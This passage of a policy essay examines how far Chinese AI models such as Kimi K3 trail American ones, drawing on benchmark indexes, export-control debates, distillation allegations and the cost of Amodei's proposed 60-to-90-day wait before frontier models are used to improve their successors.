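The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude, which may help explain why K3 is so uneven. Claude refuses advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have learned a lot about programming from those answers but little about attacks. This is a guess, and Mowshowitz noted that hacking and ordinary programming require largely the same skills. If the guess is right, K3's rank on general indexes partly reflects which answers American companies let their customers see.

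K3 also shows how much the two meanings of "behind" in Lee's estimates can differ. The four to six months refer to the age of the American models that K3 equalled. Anthropic announced a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and released it only to selected organisations. scaling01 also estimated that Chinese labs would match it about nine months after the announcement if Moonshot kept up its own pace, or 11 months after on the overall Chinese trend.

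### The figures at the end of 2026

In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis changed its index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning problems and more non-public tests. The Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng, in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), described the result in early December. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had ranked fourth on the old version, scored 47 and came 12th.

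New American releases may explain part of that fall, but Qi attributed it mainly to the new tests and thought they were an improvement because they measure long, difficult work better than the old ones. The change also undermines scaling01's forecast that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, which relied on trend lines from the old version.

The new scores are hard to reconcile with the LiveBench gap of "around 3 percent" that China Daily had reported two months earlier. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model trails the leader by 18 points, or 28% of the leader's score. The index is too new to show how many months that gap represents. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. That would be longer than any of the summer's estimates for K3 but within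 the six to 12 months that Lee himself gave in November.

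## How the claim is used in arguments about export controls and slowing down

In the interview where he gave his three-month figure, Lee also called US chip sanctions a "double edged sword" because they caused short-term trouble for Chinese firms but forced them to innovate, Free Malaysia Today reported. Officials and executives who argue about chips, or about slowing AI down, have mostly relied on other figures, such as Anthropic's six to nine months or CAISI's eight months, or have given no number. Lee's figure therefore matters in these arguments mainly as the low end of a range.

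### Whether a short lag shows that the controls failed

The simplest argument against export controls is that they were supposed to hold Chinese AI back, and R1 came close to the American frontier anyway. A stronger version is that the controls backfired, because scarcity forced Chinese engineers to be efficient and gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that the controls had failed and spurred on his Chinese competitors. He had an obvious interest in saying so, because Nvidia was losing billions of dollars in Chinese sales.

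Lee now gives the backfire argument less support than he did in 2025. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he still said in November 2026 that the controls had shaped the Chinese strategy of building competitive models with fewer resources, but he called it a misconception that they were the main reason for that strategy. He thinks Chinese companies are frugal by nature because their priorities differ from American companies' priorities. If they would have economised anyway, the controls account for less of their efficiency.

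Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had reached a similar conclusion, though he wants tighter controls. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that DeepSeek hadn't been especially short of chips. The company reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the big American labs had. Some were H800s, probably shipped before the US banned them in October 2023. Others were H20s, which were still legal, and some had probably been smuggled.

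Amodei also thought R1 came out when good reasoning models were unusually easy to build. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought large gains, and several companies could afford that. He expected that ease to disappear as spending on this stage rose to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. He thought the controls were meant to stop China from getting the millions of chips that the most advanced systems would need in 2026 or 2027, and could not stop it from getting tens of thousands. He argued that a company could hide $1 billion of purchases but not $100 billion.

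So Amodei was predicting a delayed effect, and the record since then is mixed. On Epoch AI's index, the lag grew from between three and six months at the time of Lee's interview to about eight by spring 2026, as Amodei would have expected. Kimi K3 then cut it to perhaps four to six months, during the period when the shortage was supposed to have its effect.

Chinese developers have said that a lack of advanced chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, reports that executives at leading Chinese labs worry about falling further behind for lack of computing power and blame the controls. It quotes one of them calling the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The paper also cites an estimate that Huawei would produce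 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with these labs and chose the quotations, but Lambert formed much the same impression when he visited Chinese labs.

I think the evidence of a chip shortage is fairly strong.

Lee's three-month estimate doesn't show how much US export controls have lengthened China's lag, because that depends on how far behind China would have been without them, which nobody can observe. Suppose the estimate is right. If Chinese labs with unrestricted chips would have drawn level, the controls added three months to the lag. If plentiful chips would have made the labs careless about efficiency and left them six months behind, the controls shortened the lag by three months. An eight-month lag would be just as ambiguous, so it wouldn't prove that the controls worked.

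### Chip policy since April 2025

When Lee gave his estimate, Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for those sales, which stopped them, and in July it said it would grant licences. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25%.

At least one official, David Sacks, cited the gap. In June 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he said Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind and warned that the US could lose foreign markets to China under strict rules. But officials defended the chip sales mainly as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and to deny customers to Huawei. That argument depends on the gap between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's, and a lag between AI models is poor evidence of that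 gap.

In Congress, concern about a shrinking gap has instead increased support for tighter controls. Lawmakers advanced bills in July 2026 to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Seth (2026) in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei backs three bills, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. A short lag can support loosening the controls if they don't work, or tightening them if China is getting around them.

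### Distillation

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, offered a different explanation for the short lag at the Aspen Security Forum on 15 July 2026. He put the American lead at six to nine months on average and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" without distillation, Seth reported. Chhabra said that nearly all the leading Chinese labs were doing it, and that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts involved in it each week. He didn't explain how he estimated the longer lead, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models.

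Kimi K3 came out the next day. Within a week, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of building it by covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model (AFP, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, 2026). The official also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's boss disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models (Constantin, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*, 2026).

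If Chhabra is even roughly right, the lag depends partly on how much access Chinese labs have to American models. They can't train on a model's answers before its developer lets people use it, and they get less from a restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview. The lag could grow or shrink even if the supply of chips stayed the same. Distillation also weakens the argument that R1 or K3 show the controls are useless, since copying a capability may take far fewer chips than developing it first.

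### Reactions to Kimi K3

K3 turned the size of the gap into a political argument within a day. Axios wrote in *China just erased America's AI lead* that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." It contrasted K3 with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, and with CAISI's estimate of eight months. The article also mentioned distillation, chip smuggling and the stronger American models on the way, any of which could make the lead larger than K3's rankings suggested.

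Commentators drew different lessons from the release. Sacks said it showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about US regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned why American companies were spending about $1 trillion when Chinese ones spent so much less, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*. K3's test scores don't show who is right, because one would expect a strong Chinese model if American rules were too strict, but also if American labs were wasting money or Moonshot had copied Claude.

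Axios also wrote that the Trump administration faced a dilemma, because tougher safety rules could slow American labs just as China sped up, while looser rules would raise the risk of releasing dangerous capabilities.

### Whether a short lead leaves room to slow down

American politicians used the race with China to argue against regulation well before K3. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz's view that the US should beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a Chinese lead the "biggest risk" from AI, ahead of safety or job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). If the US leads by only three months, opponents of regulation can argue that any longer pause would put China in front.

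On the opposing view, a lead gives the US time to work on safety. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, says, "Every month of lead will matter for safety too." A country that is well ahead has time to test its models properly, without the fear of a close rival that may lead both to skip precautions. Anthropic makes the same argument for tighter export controls, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

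In September 2026, Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as they led China, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to behave as intended, could greatly reduce the risk. The highest current estimates put the lead at about a year, which would cover only the low end of that range. This helps explain why he wants both to widen the lead with export controls and to seek coordination with China.

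Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. On this view, it hardly matters whether China is three months behind or eight. The size of the gap matters most to people who want a slowdown of a few months, which is roughly what Amodei proposed next.

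Bauschard objects to measuring the lead with a single number. A country can lead in models and trail in robotics or manufacturing, and a slightly better model doesn't automatically give it a military advantage. He also warns that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead was meant to prevent.

### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost

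In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause but called for legislation to slow AI development. He proposed, among other measures, a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their successors faster than people can check them.

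The simplest way to estimate the cost is to assume that one wait delays the American frontier by its full length and that China carries on at the same pace:

| American lead | Share used by a 60-day wait | Share used by a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Two thirds | All |
| 6 months | A third | Half |
| 8 months | A quarter | Three eighths |
| 12 months | A sixth | A quarter |

By this reckoning, the gap of about three months that Lee gave in March 2025 would make the proposal very risky, while the eight-month gap CAISI found would leave room for it. Amodei himself answers the objection about China by arguing that the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees.

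The table overstates the effect of a single wait by treating it as a complete stop, when researchers could keep working with older models. It also understates the total effect by counting only one wait, when the rule would apply again to each major new model. Lifland modelled the combined effect, assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. In the model, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The first delay would use up two thirds of a three-month lead. The second would use up all of a three-month lead, or about half of an eight-month lead. Lifland stresses that both estimates are highly uncertain.

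The lag may also understate the time available for a slowdown. That time depends on how long China will need to match today's best American model. By scaling01's forecasts, Chinese labs would need about six to eight months after K3's release to match Mythos Preview, somewhat longer than K3's own lag.

The assumption that China's pace wouldn't change is probably the weakest. If Chinese labs learn from American releases, delaying those releases slows the Chinese labs too. If a fraction f of an American delay D carries over to China, the lead shrinks by (1 − f) × D. When f is a half, a 90-day delay cuts a three-month lead in half, and when f is 1, the lead stays the same.

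*America First*, a Substack essay written after K3's release, uses this reasoning to suggest that the US might be able to slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. It points to an apparent tension between the common claims that Chinese labs depend on copying American models and that they would overtake American labs if those labs slowed down. The essay calls its suggestion speculation, since nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones. Lee's moon-landing comparison gives some reason to think that Chinese progress would depend partly on American progress even without distillation, because Chinese teams benefit from knowing that something can be done.

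Amodei's proposal might not slow Chinese labs immediately, though. As described, the 60 to 90 day wait restricts using a new model for AI research, but not selling it. A Chinese lab could train on the model's answers during the wait, while the American company that built it couldn't use it to improve its next model. The delay would affect Chinese labs only later, when that next model came out late.

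Lee also objects to the idea of a race itself. He told Fortune in November 2026 that "Chinese companies are born to make money" and that winning the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) was not their main purpose. He attributed China's open-weight models to competition between venture-funded companies, not to an organised government campaign. If he is right, an American slowdown is less likely to prompt China to speed up.

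But companies that don't want AGI may still try to overtake a rival that has slowed down, because better models also attract customers. The Chinese government also has its own aims. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that state-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, and that Xi Jinping has called for an "independent, controllable" AI system. Lee's view that the US is far ahead on breakthroughs may be the better reason to doubt that China would race ahead, since a country that relies on other countries' breakthroughs would find it harder to keep up its pace once those countries slowed down.
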